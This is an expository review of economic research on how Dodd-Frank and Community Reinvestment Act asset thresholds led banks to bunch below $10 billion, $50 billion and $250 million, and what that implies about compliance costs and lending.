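In *Watch what they do, not what they say*, Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021) found that after the Act, banks clustered below $10 billion and $50 billion, where duties begin, but not below $20 billion or $40 billion, where none of the Act's duties begin. They compared cumulative distributions of bank size around the four amounts to check whether managers might simply prefer to stay under round numbers, which would look like avoidance of the rules. They made this check before using the size distribution to estimate what the rules cost banks.

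This placebo test repeats the method where the law should have no effect. There was no bulge at $20 billion, so a general preference for round numbers is an unlikely explanation. There was also none at $10 billion before 2010, which makes it unlikely that banks were drawn to that number because it adds a digit to their size. The cause must have begun around the time of the Act and applied around $10 billion in particular. The Act's requirements fit both conditions, though the test cannot separate the effects of the cap on debit card fees, consumer examinations and stress tests, since all of them begin at the same size.

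The placebo result is much stronger at $20 billion than at $40 billion. Alvero and colleagues also ran their statistical model at both sizes. The model converts an excess of banks below a threshold into an implied cost, as a share of annual profit. At $20 billion the implied cost was 0.004%, with a standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty) of 0.003%. At $40 billion it was 0.008%, but the standard error was 0.071%, so the data are compatible with any cost up to about 0.15%. The estimate for the real threshold at $50 billion is 0.106%, and the test could easily have missed a distortion of that size at $40 billion.

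### The weaker evidence at $50 billion

Morgan and Yang found no systematic evidence at $50 billion "one way or the other", because only a handful of holding companies were near it. Their result leaves open whether banks avoided the threshold, so it does not contradict the bulge that Alvero and colleagues found.

Alvero and colleagues had more data than Morgan and Yang. According to their conference slides, their two sample periods were 2001 to 2010 and 2010 to 2019, while Morgan and Yang's were five years each. But the extra quarters did not necessarily add many banks. Alvero and colleagues' graph covers $48 billion to $52 billion. Hou and Warusawitharana's counts for 2015 to 2017 imply that only about one company would have been in that range in a typical quarter if companies were spread evenly on each side of the threshold. New York Community Bancorp, which stayed at around $49 billion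 for years, could have produced a large part of the bulge by itself.

Hou and Warusawitharana's ratio at $50 billion is just as fragile. If one company had moved from just below the threshold to just above it, the averages for 2015 to 2017 would have been 2.4 below and 2.8 above, and the apparent bunching would have disappeared. Another possible reason they mention for the lack of growth among large banks is that regulators discouraged some mergers that would have taken banks past $50 billion, because the Act requires the Federal Reserve to consider financial stability when it reviews a merger.

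A wider range includes more banks, but because larger banks are scarcer, more than half of the banks in it would fall below the midpoint even without a threshold. In the Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019 Tailoring Framework* (2026), about 75% of observations between $40 billion and $60 billion were below $50 billion from 2016 until the new rules took effect. If the number of banks above any given size halves each time the size doubles, 60% of the banks in that range would be below $50 billion without a threshold. Hou and Warusawitharana's figures for 2003 to 2006 give 59%. The excess below the threshold is therefore about 15 percentage points, rather than the 25 that a comparison with an even split would give.

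The adjustment matters less at $10 billion. Under the same assumption, about 55% of banks between $9 billion and $11 billion would be below the threshold, which is still far from 77%.

The model's estimates at $50 billion are also inconclusive. The implied cost rose from 0.029% of profit before the Act, when it should have been zero, to 0.106% after it. The standard errors are 0.034% and 0.046%, so the increase could be due to chance. The best evidence for bunching at $50 billion is probably that it faded after Congress raised the threshold in 2018.

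### Counting the same banks many times

All of these studies count a bank once for every quarter it spends in the range. A bank with $9.8 billion in assets in March will probably have close to $9.8 billion in June, so the June figure adds little new information. Statistical tests that treat the quarters as independent will overstate how certain the result is.

Counting the same banks in several quarters could make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Morgan and Yang's counts imply roughly 350 observations before the Act and at least 280 after it. If those observations were independent, a gap of 29 points would be overwhelming evidence of a change. But if each bank stayed in the range for ten quarters and its size hardly changed, the data would amount to about 35 banks before the Act and 28 after. With samples that small, the gap would have to be about 34 points to be significant at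 the 95% confidence level in a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The effective sample sizes are somewhere between these two cases, because banks do grow and shrink from one quarter to the next. Morgan and Yang report no adjustment for repeated banks, and Alvero and colleagues also calculate their standard errors as if each observation were independent.

Counting the same banks repeatedly makes the stated 99% confidence too high, but it does not explain away the pattern at $10 billion. Different teams found that pattern using different ranges and years, and they did not find it at the other sizes they checked. Hou and Warusawitharana also ran a placebo test at $25 billion, where the average ratio was 1.4 both before and after the crisis. The evidence at $50 billion is weaker because the results are already marginal, and correcting for repeated banks would weaken them further.

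### What the banks may have been doing

The distribution of bank sizes does not show whether a bank with $9.9 billion in assets sold loans to get down from $10.4 billion or grew to $9.9 billion and stopped. Alvero and colleagues write that banks "shrink" to avoid the rules, but in their model this means that a bank is smaller than it would have been without the threshold, even if it never cut anything. Morgan and Yang's crossing test is more informative because it shows that fewer banks moved up across the threshold, but it does not count the banks that came down from above $10 billion.

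The share of banks below the threshold can also rise without any bank staying small. A bank that jumps from $9.8 billion to $13 billion through an acquisition never appears between $10 billion and $11 billion. Before the Act, it might have grown slowly through that range and added several observations above the threshold. A switch from gradual growth to acquisitions would leave a gap just above $10 billion even if banks crossed as often as before. Morgan and Yang's crossing test also helps address this problem, because it counts such a jump as a crossing, and crossings still became less frequent.

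Year-end reductions have the opposite effect on the distribution, because a bank that drops below $10 billion only in December still has three of its four quarterly observations above the threshold. The crossing test would detect it, because such a bank never spends four quarters in a row above $10 billion.

Many banks that stopped below the $10 billion threshold probably only delayed crossing it. Marsh and Jacobs (2026), in *What Explains Bank Asset Growth Since the Global Financial Crisis*, found that 61 of the banks with less than $10 billion in assets in mid-2010 had crossed the threshold by the end of 2024. A bank that stayed at $9.8 billion for three years before crossing and one that stayed there permanently would both have added to the bunching in Morgan and Yang's data.

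### Whether smaller banks are a problem

A bank can stay below a threshold without harming anyone. If it stays at $9.9 billion by selling $300 million of mortgages to another bank, the borrowers keep their loans and only the lender changes. But if it turns away sound businesses that cannot borrow elsewhere, the economy is worse off. The distribution of bank sizes is the same in both cases, so it cannot show whether avoidance did harm.

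Morgan and Yang argue that avoidance could be a benefit, because a rule that discourages banks from growing might limit the danger from very large ones more efficiently than a blunter restriction. Researchers who find similar effects in environmental regulation sometimes call them an unintended consequence.

This idea comes from the 2013 speech, published by the Federal Reserve, in which Jeremy Stein made his comparison with a progressive tax. Stein supposed, for the sake of argument, that society would be better off with less of the industry in a few very large banks. By "size" he meant everything that makes a bank's failure dangerous, including its complexity and its ties to other firms. He compared two ways to reduce it, using the economist Martin Weitzman's distinction between regulating quantities and regulating prices. A cap on size limits quantity and stops every bank at the same point,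 however much it would gain from growing. Capital requirements that rise with size work more like a price, because a bank with a good reason to grow can accept the higher requirement, while a bank with a weak reason will stop.

In *If the Fed Knows Banks Are Too Big*, Kwak (2013) quotes Stein as saying that if the largest banks hardly changed, "the implicit tax was too small, and should be ratcheted up."

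The argument supports a progressive tax, which burdens the largest banks most, better than it supports the $10 billion threshold, which most burdens banks that would otherwise be just above it. The threshold also gives a bank like Old National a reason to grow by $2 billion at once, which is counterproductive if the aim is to keep banks small.

Hou and Warusawitharana found that the total assets of banks with more than $250 billion each fell sharply relative to the economy between 2009 and 2017. They consider this good for financial stability but caution that it does not prove the new rules caused the decline. Over the same years, the number of banks with $10 billion to $50 billion in assets rose, and their combined assets grew faster than the economy.

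## Estimating the cost of the rules from the clustering

The more the duties that begin at $10 billion cost a bank, the more growth it would forgo to avoid them, and the bigger the bulge of banks below the threshold would be. Alvero and colleagues used this reasoning to estimate the cost in a paper published in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2023. The estimate does not rely on what bankers told Congress or the press. Their IMF working paper of February 2022 sets out the calculations in full, and its two main estimates match those in their June 2021 draft.

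### How a bank chooses between shrinking and paying

Banks in the model differ in productivity, which covers anything apart from regulation that affects how large a bank wants to be, such as its deposit base or market power. A more productive bank can raise more deposits at a given interest rate. Every bank lends at the same market rate but has to pay depositors a higher rate to grow. Without the threshold, a bank would grow to its undistorted size, the point where the extra interest costs as much as the extra loans earn.

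The model represents the rules as a tax that takes a fixed share of a bank's entire profit if the bank is at or above the threshold. The tax stands for everything the bank loses by crossing, minus anything it gains, such as cheaper funding because investors trust a more closely supervised bank.

Banks that would be only slightly above the threshold without the tax are better off staying below it, and much larger banks are better off paying the tax. The marginal bank is between these two groups and does equally well either way. Every bank whose size without the tax would be between the threshold and the marginal bank's size without the tax stays at the threshold.

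### From the marginal bank's size to the cost

Let T be the threshold and S the size the marginal bank would choose without it. The gap between them, d, is the natural logarithm of S ÷ T, which is close to the percentage difference when the gap is small. The bank's profit is its assets multiplied by its margin, the difference between the rate it charges borrowers and the rate it pays depositors. Suppose the deposit rate rises by k for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the bank's assets.

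At size S, growing by another 1% would add nothing to profit. The bank would earn its margin on the new assets, but the deposit rate would rise by 1% of k on all its funding. These two amounts are equal only if the margin is k. If the bank shrinks to T, the deposit rate falls by k × d and the margin widens to k × (1 + d). Its options are then:

profit from crossing = S × k × (1 − cost share)

profit from staying = T × k × (1 + d)

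The marginal bank is indifferent, so the two profits are equal. The k cancels out, and T ÷ S is the same as e^(−d), which leaves:

cost share = 1 − (d + 1)e^(−d)

A researcher can estimate the cost as a share of profit from bank sizes alone. Interest rates and profits are needed only to convert that share into dollars.

### Finding the marginal bank

No filing records S, the size a bank would have chosen without the threshold, so Alvero and colleagues inferred it from the sizes of banks near the threshold. They assumed that undistorted sizes follow a power law, in which each doubling of size reduces the number of banks by the same proportion. They then looked for the cost that made the sizes in the filings most likely.

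The basic model predicts no banks between T and S, but the filings show many. The estimation therefore lets a bank's reported assets differ from its chosen size by a random amount, since deposits fluctuate and the rules measure size in slightly different ways. At $10 billion, the standard deviation of these differences was 4.3%, or about $430 million.

The data cover the third quarter of 2010 to the second quarter of 2018. Alvero and colleagues used banks with $3 billion to $40 billion in assets for the lower threshold and banks with more than $40 billion for the upper one.

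| | $10 billion threshold | $50 billion threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal bank's undistorted size | $10.973 billion | $52.393 billion |
| d | 0.0929 | 0.0468 |
| (d + 1)e^(−d) | 0.9959 | 0.9989 |
| Cost as a share of annual profit | 0.41% | 0.11% |
| Standard error | 0.066% | 0.046% |

The 95% range is about 0.28% to 0.53% at $10 billion and 0.02% to 0.20% at $50 billion. Both ranges are too narrow, because the same banks appear in the data repeatedly.

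The placebo test applies the model to the period before the Act, when the estimated cost at $10 billion should be zero. The estimated size of the marginal bank was $10.002 billion, and the estimated cost was 0.005% of profit, with a standard error of 0.003%. That standard error understates the uncertainty, because the formula is almost flat when d is close to zero. The standard error of the marginal bank's size is $239 million, which would allow a cost of up to about 0.10%. This is still only a quarter of the estimate for the period after the Act, so the placebo test supports the result at $10 billion. Placebo tests at other sizes also showed no clear cost, although the one at $40 billion was weak.

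The estimates change little under other assumptions about the data. When Alvero and colleagues replaced the power law with a log-normal distribution, they estimated 0.34% and 0.12%. When they dropped the first three years after the Act, in case banks had needed time to adjust, the estimate at $10 billion was 0.43%.

The fitted model reproduces only part of the clustering. Between 2001 and 2007, the filings had 1.09 observations of banks with $10 billion to $11 billion in assets for every one with $9 billion to $10 billion. After the Act, the ratio was 0.42. In the simulated economy, it falls from 0.88 to 0.56, about half as far. This suggests that the estimated cost may be somewhat low even if the model is right.

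### Why giving up 9% of assets costs so little

To stay at $10 billion, the marginal bank gives up almost 9% of its undistorted assets, but only 0.41% of its profit. With the sample's average margin of 1.62% of assets, the calculation is:

profit given up on $973 million of assets = $15.76 million

interest saved on the remaining $10 billion = $15.04 million

net cost of staying small = $0.72 million

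The bank saves interest because it needs fewer deposits and can pay about 0.15 percentage points less on all of them. This saving nearly offsets the income lost on the assets it gives up, because the bank started at its most profitable size. If a small reduction in assets had changed its profit by much, a different size would have been more profitable. The lost profit grows roughly with the square of the reduction, so doubling the reduction would about quadruple the loss.

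The estimate is a small difference between two large numbers, so it depends heavily on how much the bank saves by shrinking. Suppose a bank's size depends on how many good borrowers it can find, and deposits are easy to get at the going rate. A bank that turns borrowers away then loses the profit on their loans and saves very little on its other funding. At a profit of 1% on the last $973 million of assets, staying at $10 billion would cost the bank $9.7 million a year. The same clustering would then imply that the rules cost more than ten times the model's estimate.

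Alvero and colleagues considered whether the deposit rate might rise at a changing pace as a bank grows. Before the Act, banks near $10 billion earned an average of 2.3% on assets and banks near $11 billion earned 2.1%. From this difference, they estimate in the working paper that the error could be 0.039% of profit, which seems to be about ten times too low. The formula for the error requires the change in margin per unit of log size, but they used the change between two sizes that are only about 0.095 units apart. With the units corrected, the possible error is about 0.4% of profit, which is as large as the estimated cost and would bring it close to zero.

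This means that the formula is less robust than the working paper claims. The same clustering could imply a cost well above or well below 0.41%, depending on how profit changes with size. The comparison does not prove that the cost was zero, because it is between different banks, and a single bank's margin might change differently as it grows.

### The cost in dollars

At the sample's average profit of 1.6% of assets, a bank with $50 billion earns $800 million a year. It is subject to the duties that begin at both thresholds, which together cost it an estimated 0.52% of profit:

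duties from $10 billion = $800 million × 0.41% = $3.28 million

duties from $50 billion = $800 million × 0.11% = $0.88 million

The total of $4.16 million would pay for 52 compliance officers at $80,000 each. Zywicki attributes all of it to crossing the $50 billion threshold "alone", which overstates that threshold's cost almost fivefold. The estimates also include the revenue that banks lose to the debit fee cap, although Zywicki claims they leave it out. Alvero and colleagues list the Durbin Amendment, which imposed the cap, among the duties that begin at $10 billion, and their method captures any added expense or lost income that makes a bank want to stay below the threshold. Adding debit losses to the 0.41% would therefore count them twice.

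Even the $3.28 million figure is a large extrapolation. The 0.41% comes from the behavior of banks with close to $10 billion in assets, and applying it to a bank five times larger assumes that the cost grows in proportion to profit. That assumption is reasonable for debit fees, but much less so for a risk committee or a stress-testing team.

For a bank with $10 billion in assets, the estimated cost is 0.41% of $160 million, or about $660,000 a year. With the higher margins that banks of this size earned before the Act, it would be about $900,000.

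### Effects on lending and on other banks

Banks that limit their growth to stay below a threshold might also lend less, which would affect their borrowers. To estimate this effect, Alvero and colleagues simulated an economy with and without the Act's thresholds. They allowed new banks to enter, existing banks to grow or exit, and the lending rate to adjust until the supply of loans matched demand.

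| Outcome | Change caused by the thresholds |
|---|---|
| Total lending | −0.065% |
| Lending rate | +0.046% |
| Output of firms that borrow from banks | −0.020% |
| Number of banks | −0.18% |
| Share of assets at banks with $10 billion to $50 billion | −0.22% |
| Share of assets at banks above $50 billion | +0.022% |

These are percentage changes, so the lending rate rises from 4.924% to about 4.926%. A firm with a $1 million loan would pay about $23 more a year.

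Large banks gain market share in the simulation, even though they face the most rules, because mid-sized banks keep themselves small and fewer founders open new banks, expecting to face the rules if they succeed. But the gain is tiny. The actual share of assets at banks above $50 billion rose from 79.1% before the Act to 82.9% after it, and by the model's estimate the thresholds account for almost none of that increase. In the model, the Act also accounts for only 3% of the decline in banks' market values after the crisis.

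The simulation requires many more assumptions than the cost estimate. It treats all bank assets as lending, although a bank can shrink by selling securities without affecting its borrowers. It also leaves out nonbank lenders, which could take over some of the lost business. And because the simulation takes the cost of the rules from the clustering estimate, its effects would be too small if that estimate were too low.

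### Why banks reported much larger losses

The model's estimate of $660,000 a year is far below the $4 million to $12 million that banks expected to lose in debit fees alone. The difference is even greater at the $50 billion threshold, where New York Community Bancorp expected crossing to cost $26 million, about thirty times the model's $880,000.

The method can also produce large estimates. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) applied a similar approach to disclosure and governance rules for listed companies and estimated a total compliance cost of 4.1% of market value for the median U.S. public firm. That is about ten times the effect of a permanent 0.41% tax on a bank's profit, which would reduce the bank's value by about 0.41%.

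Alvero and colleagues suspect that banks exaggerate the cost of the rules to get them loosened, and Columbia Business School's summary of the research, *Avoiding Future Bank Collapse*, emphasizes this explanation. The working paper compares its estimate with four others that range from 0.9% to 9.9% of profit, the highest of which comes from a survey of only ten banks. But this comparison is weak evidence of exaggeration, because the model measures only the extra cost of crossing a threshold and excludes the cost of rules that apply to every bank. One of the four, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, estimates the cost of new staff at community banks, most of which are far below $10 billion in assets. Industry totals have the same problem, including the figure of more than $50 billion a year in Rice University's *Bank compliance costs jumped more than $50B a year after Dodd-Frank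 Act* (2019).

Banks are also unlikely to have exaggerated their debit losses by a factor of six or more, because they can calculate them fairly accurately. But they can recover some of the money through higher account fees, and the model estimates the cost after any recovery. If banks recovered 90%, as Kay and colleagues reported in 2018, the net loss would be $400,000 to $1.2 million, which is consistent with the model. If they recovered 30%, as the earlier version of that study found, it would be $2.8 million to $8.4 million. Old National's chief executive thought his bank would have to reach $12 billion to $12.5 billion to come out ahead. Under the model's formula, that implies a cost of 1.5% to 2.1% of profit, or $2.4 million to $3.4 million a year for a $10 billion bank. Fee recovery probably explains only part of the difference.

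Alvero and colleagues compared banks that were above $10 billion when the Act passed with banks between $3 billion and $10 billion. They found no significant increase in the larger banks' staff, salaries or administrative expenses, but the comparison could easily have missed a cost several times the model's estimate. The 95% range for administrative expenses includes an increase of about $2.3 million a year at a $10 billion bank, and the range for salaries includes an increase of more than $11 million.

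Banks that avoided the debit cap by shrinking only in December could also have lowered the main estimate, which uses assets at every quarter-end. But Alvero and colleagues repeated the estimate using only year-end assets and got very similar results, so this is probably not the main reason.

A more serious problem is that the model's banks grow over time but can change size at any moment without losing future business. A bank growing at the sample's average rate of 7.7% a year would go from $10 billion to $10.973 billion in about 15 months, so many banks were really choosing how long to wait before crossing the threshold, and dozens did eventually cross. A business customer that a bank turns away while it waits may keep its account elsewhere for years. A bank that expects this might keep growing even if the rules will cost it several million dollars a year. The model would produce too low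 an estimate of the rules' cost from that decision.

Banks also have limited control over their size. Customers can deposit money at any time, and a bank that has committed to a loan cannot easily withdraw it. The model treats the resulting differences in size as random deviations from the size a bank chose. It does not allow for banks that could not limit their growth, or for banks like Texas Capital that had little reason to limit it because they had almost no debit income to protect.

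Assuming that every bank responds can make a large cost look small. If every bank near $10 billion could respond freely and faced a cost of $4 million a year, the formula implies that all banks that would otherwise have between $10 billion and $12.7 billion in assets would stay at the threshold. At $10 million a year, the range would extend to about $15 billion. The filings show no such clustering, and Morgan and Yang found no shift in the distribution between $11 billion and $13 billion.

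But if only a third of banks responded, they would have to come from a range about three times as wide to produce the same bulge. The range would reach $12.9 billion, and the implied cost would be $4.4 million a year. If only a fifth responded, the range would reach $14.9 billion and the implied cost would be $9.7 million a year. This rough calculation assumes that banks are spread evenly above the threshold, but its results are close to the debit losses that banks reported. *Three Essays in Financial Economics* (Alvero, 2022) presents a separate bunching method for noisy data, with an extension for cases where some of those affected do not respond to a threshold.

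The evidence at $10 billion points more to delayed crossings and limited control over size, and partly to fee recovery, than to exaggeration. Some banks clustered below the threshold, but many others grew past it, and the model can explain those others only if the rules cost little or banks missed their intended size by large random amounts. The model's estimate of $660,000 is therefore better treated as a minimum than as the typical cost of crossing.

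Exaggeration is harder to rule out at the $50 billion threshold. New York Community Bancorp wanted Congress to raise the threshold, and outsiders had no simple way to check its $26 million figure, which did not come from a public fee cap and a count of card purchases. The model's estimate is no more reliable at that size, because it depends on the behavior of a few banks.

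## Growth and lending at banks just below the thresholds

To find out whether banks' efforts to stay below a threshold affect borrowers, economists have compared growth, lending and loan prices at banks near the threshold with those at other banks, before and after it took effect.

### Comparing two changes

The usual method is difference-in-differences, which Kay and colleagues also used to measure lost debit income. It compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group, as in this made-up example:

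| Group | Yearly growth before the Act | Yearly growth after the Act | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks just below $10 billion | 8% | 3% | −5 points |
| Other banks | 7% | 5% | −2 points |
| Difference | +1 point | −2 points | −3 points |

After the Act, growth fell by 5 percentage points at banks just below the threshold and by 2 points at other banks, perhaps because of a weak economy. The estimated effect of the threshold is the difference between these declines, 3 points. Comparing the two groups only after the Act would give an estimate of 2 points, because banks near the threshold had grown faster than the others before it.

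The 3-point estimate is correct only if growth in both groups would have fallen by the same 2 points without the Act. Researchers cannot observe this, so they check whether growth in the two groups rose and fell together in earlier years. If it did, the assumption is more plausible, but a later shock could still have hit one group harder.

### Why the comparison group is hard to choose

Banks choose their own size, which makes it hard to sort them into groups for comparison. A bank growing by 10% a year takes one year to go from $9 billion to $9.9 billion, while one growing by 2% a year takes almost five. A sample of banks in that range will therefore overrepresent slow-growing banks, even if no law discourages growth.

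Subtracting the earlier period removes this bias if the bias was equally strong before the Act. But the Act changed which banks stayed in the range. Texas Capital, which had little debit income to lose, kept growing past $10 billion, while Old National held back for a year. If the banks that held back lent to different kinds of customers, their loan rates could differ from other banks' for that reason alone.

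Researchers can avoid this problem by grouping banks by their size before the law passed and keeping those groups fixed. But a bank with $7 billion in assets in 2009 might have grown to $9.8 billion by 2014 and then stopped to stay below the threshold. It would still count as unaffected, so researchers would underestimate the threshold's effect.

No comparison group for banks just below the threshold is ideal. Banks with $1 billion in assets are far from the threshold but have different customers. Banks with $12 billion are more similar, but they have to follow the new rules, which may have changed their lending too.

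### Slower growth and higher loan rates below the thresholds

Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, studied banks just below the Act's thresholds. Their evidence includes an event study, which measures how share prices react to news. If bank shares in general fall 1% on the day a bill advances, and shares of banks above a threshold fall 1.5%, the extra 0.5 percentage points is an estimate of what investors expect the bill to cost those banks.

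The share-price reactions implied that investors expected greater costs for banks above the thresholds, even after allowing for any benefits of closer supervision.

An event study covers only a few days at a time, so slow changes in the economy distort it less than they distort a comparison of growth over several years. But the effect may be small. If crossing $10 billion costs a bank only 0.41% of profit, as the bunching suggests, ordinary trading can move its share price by more than that in a day, so the method needs many banks or several pieces of news to detect the effect. Other news can also move bank shares, as Europe's debt crisis did in the spring and early summer of 2010, while Congress was finishing the bill.

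Bouwman and colleagues also found that banks just below a threshold grew their total assets, risk-weighted assets and loans more slowly. The slowdown in risk-weighted assets and loans suggests that the banks held back their main business rather than only holding fewer government bonds. Treasury bonds add nothing to risk-weighted assets, so holding fewer of them would slow growth only in total assets.

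A bank can hold fewer loans without making fewer. When Old National sold mortgages to stay below $10 billion, the borrowers kept their loans, but a study of balance sheets would count the sale as a reduction in lending.

Loan rates are more direct evidence of an effect on borrowers. Banks just below a threshold charged higher rates on commercial loans, according to Bouwman and colleagues. They suggest that a bank near the threshold, with little room to grow before crossing it, wants any growth it accepts to be especially profitable.

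*Dodd-Frank Law Is Falling Short*, a commentary by Gelinas for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank critical of the Act, described the study before its publication. The study covered about 15 years of corporate loan rates and found that banks just below the thresholds grew more slowly than larger banks, whose behavior had not changed. Gelinas reports that the researchers also considered whether the higher rates arose because the banks were making riskier loans or because their borrowers had few other lenders to choose from.

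Gelinas overstates the case in concluding that every one of these explanations is bad for economic growth. Suppose a bank has $300 million of loans at 4% and $700 million at 6%, for an average of 5.4%. If it stops making the 4% loans, its average rate rises to 6% without any borrower paying more. The customers it turned away may get the same 4% from another bank. The economy suffers if they cannot, or if the remaining customers pay more for the same loan.

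### Small-business loans just above $10 billion

Dhasmana (2026) looked for higher loan prices on the other side of the threshold in *Regulatory Thresholds and the Supply of Small Business Credit*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore that is not peer-reviewed. The study uses loans from the U.S. Small Business Administration's 7(a) program, in which the agency guarantees part of each loan. The guarantee averaged 64% in this sample, which limits how much of the variation in interest rates comes from borrower risk.

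Dhasmana measured each loan's spread, which is its interest rate minus the prime rate, a standard benchmark for business loans. Dhasmana fitted one line through the spreads of banks below $10 billion in assets and another through the spreads of banks above it. The gap between the lines at $10 billion is the jump in spreads at the threshold. Dhasmana then compared the jump in 2006 to 2009 with the jump from 2012 onward, leaving out 2010 and 2011, when the Act was new. The main sample contains 40,902 loans from banks with roughly $6.1 billion to $16.5 billion in assets.

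Before the Act, banks just above $10 billion charged interest rates about 0.4 percentage points lower than banks just below it. Afterwards they charged about 0.46 points more, a change of 0.86 points. Other estimates of this change are as low as about 0.5 points. On a loan of $88,000, roughly the median in the sample, an increase of 0.5 to 0.86 points would add about $440 to $760 a year in interest.

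Almost half of the 0.86 points comes from the gap before the Act, which was not statistically significant. When Dhasmana dropped the banks closest to the threshold, that gap changed sign, and banks just above $10 billion appeared to have charged 0.45 points more before the Act.

The placebo tests cast more doubt on the main result. Dhasmana repeated the estimate at $6 billion, $7 billion and $8 billion, where no duties begin, and found changes of 1.0, 0.77 and 0.78 points. None was statistically significant, and in the working paper Dhasmana takes this as support for the main result. But the changes are about as large as the estimate at $10 billion, just less precisely estimated. The sample for the $6 billion test ends at about $9.9 billion, so the real threshold cannot explain the 1.0-point change there. Something else may have raised spreads at larger banks relative to smaller ones.

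The results on other loan terms are weaker. Dhasmana concludes that banks above the threshold made smaller loans with shorter terms, but neither change was distinguishable from zero. The guaranteed share of each loan rose by about 6 percentage points, which was significant only at the 90% level. Dhasmana also reports that prices rose most at banks with more commercial lending, but the published table shows an increase of 0.86 points at banks with less commercial lending and 0.2 points at banks with more. The column labels may be in the wrong order.

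It is also unclear why crossing $10 billion would make a business loan more expensive, since neither the debit cap nor the consumer bureau's examinations concern business lending. A bank could try to recover the costs of these rules from its business customers, but a competitor with $9 billion in assets could undercut it. In Alvero and colleagues' simulation, lending rates across the market barely rose.

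The higher rates that Bouwman and colleagues found below the thresholds do not necessarily conflict with higher rates above $10 billion. They studied a different set of loans, and banks on both sides could be charging more than banks far from the threshold. Banks below it might charge more because they have limited room left to grow, while banks above it might be passing on costs. But the results of the small-business loan study are too fragile to establish that banks above the threshold are passing on costs.

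### Separating the Act from the crisis

Both studies compare years before the Act with years after it, and the financial crisis falls in between. Banks were rebuilding their capital after 2010, regulators were drawing up new international capital standards, and many businesses did not want to borrow. A difference-in-differences comparison removes the effects of whatever affected all banks equally, but not the effects of a shock that was worse for regional banks with assets near $10 billion than for larger or smaller ones.

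The crisis explains the bunching less well, because banks bunched around $10 billion and not at neighboring sizes. No similarly specific evidence supports the results on loan rates, and the placebo tests in Dhasmana's study count against them.

Bordo and Duca, in a Cato Institute brief based on their 2018 working paper, report that small businesses' share of business lending had fallen by 9 percentage points since 2010, and they attribute the "vast bulk" of the decline to the Act rather than the downturn. They control for the business cycle and point out that the share kept falling while the economy recovered. This makes weak demand a less likely cause, but other lasting changes that began around 2010 would produce the same pattern. Their result also covers the Act as a whole, not the thresholds specifically. A bank far below $10 billion, for example, could have cut its lending because of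 the Act's mortgage rules.

The evidence is also limited because few companies were near each threshold. Forty thousand loans can give a precise measure of what those companies charged, but one company's lending policy may determine the price of thousands of those loans. Dhasmana's error estimates allow for this, which is partly why the results at the placebo sizes are so imprecise. The problem is worse at $50 billion, where there were even fewer companies.

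Siedlarek and Wang of the Cleveland Fed also found that the bunching at $50 billion later faded. This evidence comes from outside the crisis years, but it concerns bank size and does not establish what happened to borrowers.

### Borrowers near a $250 million threshold

Cespedes, Nickerson and Parra (2022), in *Strategically Staying Small*, traced how an asset threshold under a different law, the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, affected borrowers. The act encourages banks to lend in low- and moderate-income neighborhoods. A 1995 reform divided banks into two classes at $250 million in assets, one-fortieth of the $10 billion Dodd-Frank threshold.

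Banks in the larger class had to pass tests of their investments and branches as well as their lending, and had to disclose where they made small-business loans. Examiners visited them about every two years. Smaller banks had a simpler lending test about every five years. A bank counted as small if it had ended either of the previous two years with assets below $250 million, so it could end every other year above the threshold and remain in the smaller class.

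Between 1996 and 2004, banks bunched below $250 million in assets. They had not done so before the reform, and they did not bunch below $150 million or $350 million. Cespedes and colleagues estimate the excess at 410 to 598 yearly observations, depending on how they calculate the distribution expected without the threshold. That is about 46 to 66 extra banks in an average year, compared with about six extra companies near $10 billion.

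To measure growth, they sorted banks by their assets in 1994, before the reform. Banks that had $200 million to $250 million that year grew more slowly after 1995 than other banks did, after allowing for earlier differences. The size of the slowdown depended on the comparison group:

- 2.4 percentage points a year compared with all other banks
- 3.7 points compared with other banks below $500 million
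- 4.4 points compared with other banks below $350 million

Average growth in the sample was 5.6% a year after inflation, so even the lowest estimate is a large reduction. The two groups grew in parallel from 1989 to 1994, and the gap opened in 1995. Still, the median bank in the full sample had $65 million in assets, so many of the comparison banks were far smaller than those near the threshold.

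The slowdown probably meant that many banks crossed the threshold later. A bank with $225 million in assets would reach $250 million in about 16 months at the sample's average growth rate plus inflation of about 2.4%, or in about 35 months if it grew 4.4 percentage points more slowly. The 4.4-point slowdown is an average across banks that stopped below the threshold and others that kept growing.

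In 2005 regulators moved banks with $250 million to $1 billion in assets into a new class with lighter tests, and the bunching at $250 million disappeared. This is good evidence that the heavier tests had caused the bunching. But none appeared at $1 billion, where the heavier tests now began. Cespedes and colleagues suggest that banks near $1 billion had already built the systems they needed for those tests, so they would save little by staying below the threshold. A threshold whose main cost is a one-time investment would discourage only banks that have not yet made that investment.

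Loan growth at banks near the threshold fell by 5.2 percentage points relative to the comparison banks, and growth in cash fell by 6.6 points. The banks near the threshold also earned more net interest per dollar of loans, and slightly fewer of their loans went bad. This fits the idea that a bank with limited room to grow picks its best loans. It is also evidence against the suggestion that such banks earn higher rates by taking more risk, at least among banks of this size.

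Cespedes and colleagues examined decisions on new loans, which balance sheets do not show, using 1.23 million mortgage applications to about 2,000 banks. After the reform, banks just below the threshold became 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points less likely to approve loans that counted toward the law's lending goals, relative to their other mortgages and to other banks. The average approval rate was 87.4%. The difference amounts to one or two extra rejections per hundred applications from the borrowers the law was meant to help.

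Part of that gap could instead come from the comparison group, which included banks with $250 million to $350 million in assets. Those banks faced the tougher tests after 1995. If the tests led them to approve more of the loans that counted, banks below the threshold would look stricter even if they had changed nothing.

Other banks did not lend noticeably more in the neighborhoods where the banks near the threshold had been active. Some rejected applicants may therefore have gone without a mortgage, but the test covers only other banks, and mortgage companies may have lent to these applicants instead.

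Cespedes and colleagues also found effects on local business. In counties where the share of bank branches belonging to banks just below the threshold was one standard deviation higher, the proportion of workplaces with fewer than 20 employees fell by about 0.06 percentage points after the reform. That proportion was already falling by 0.09 points a year, so the effect equals about eight months of that decline. Patents by independent inventors and small new firms fell by about 4%, but this result was barely statistically significant. It also depends on a long chain of causes from a bank's growth plans to an inventor's patent, so the mortgage evidence deserves more weight.

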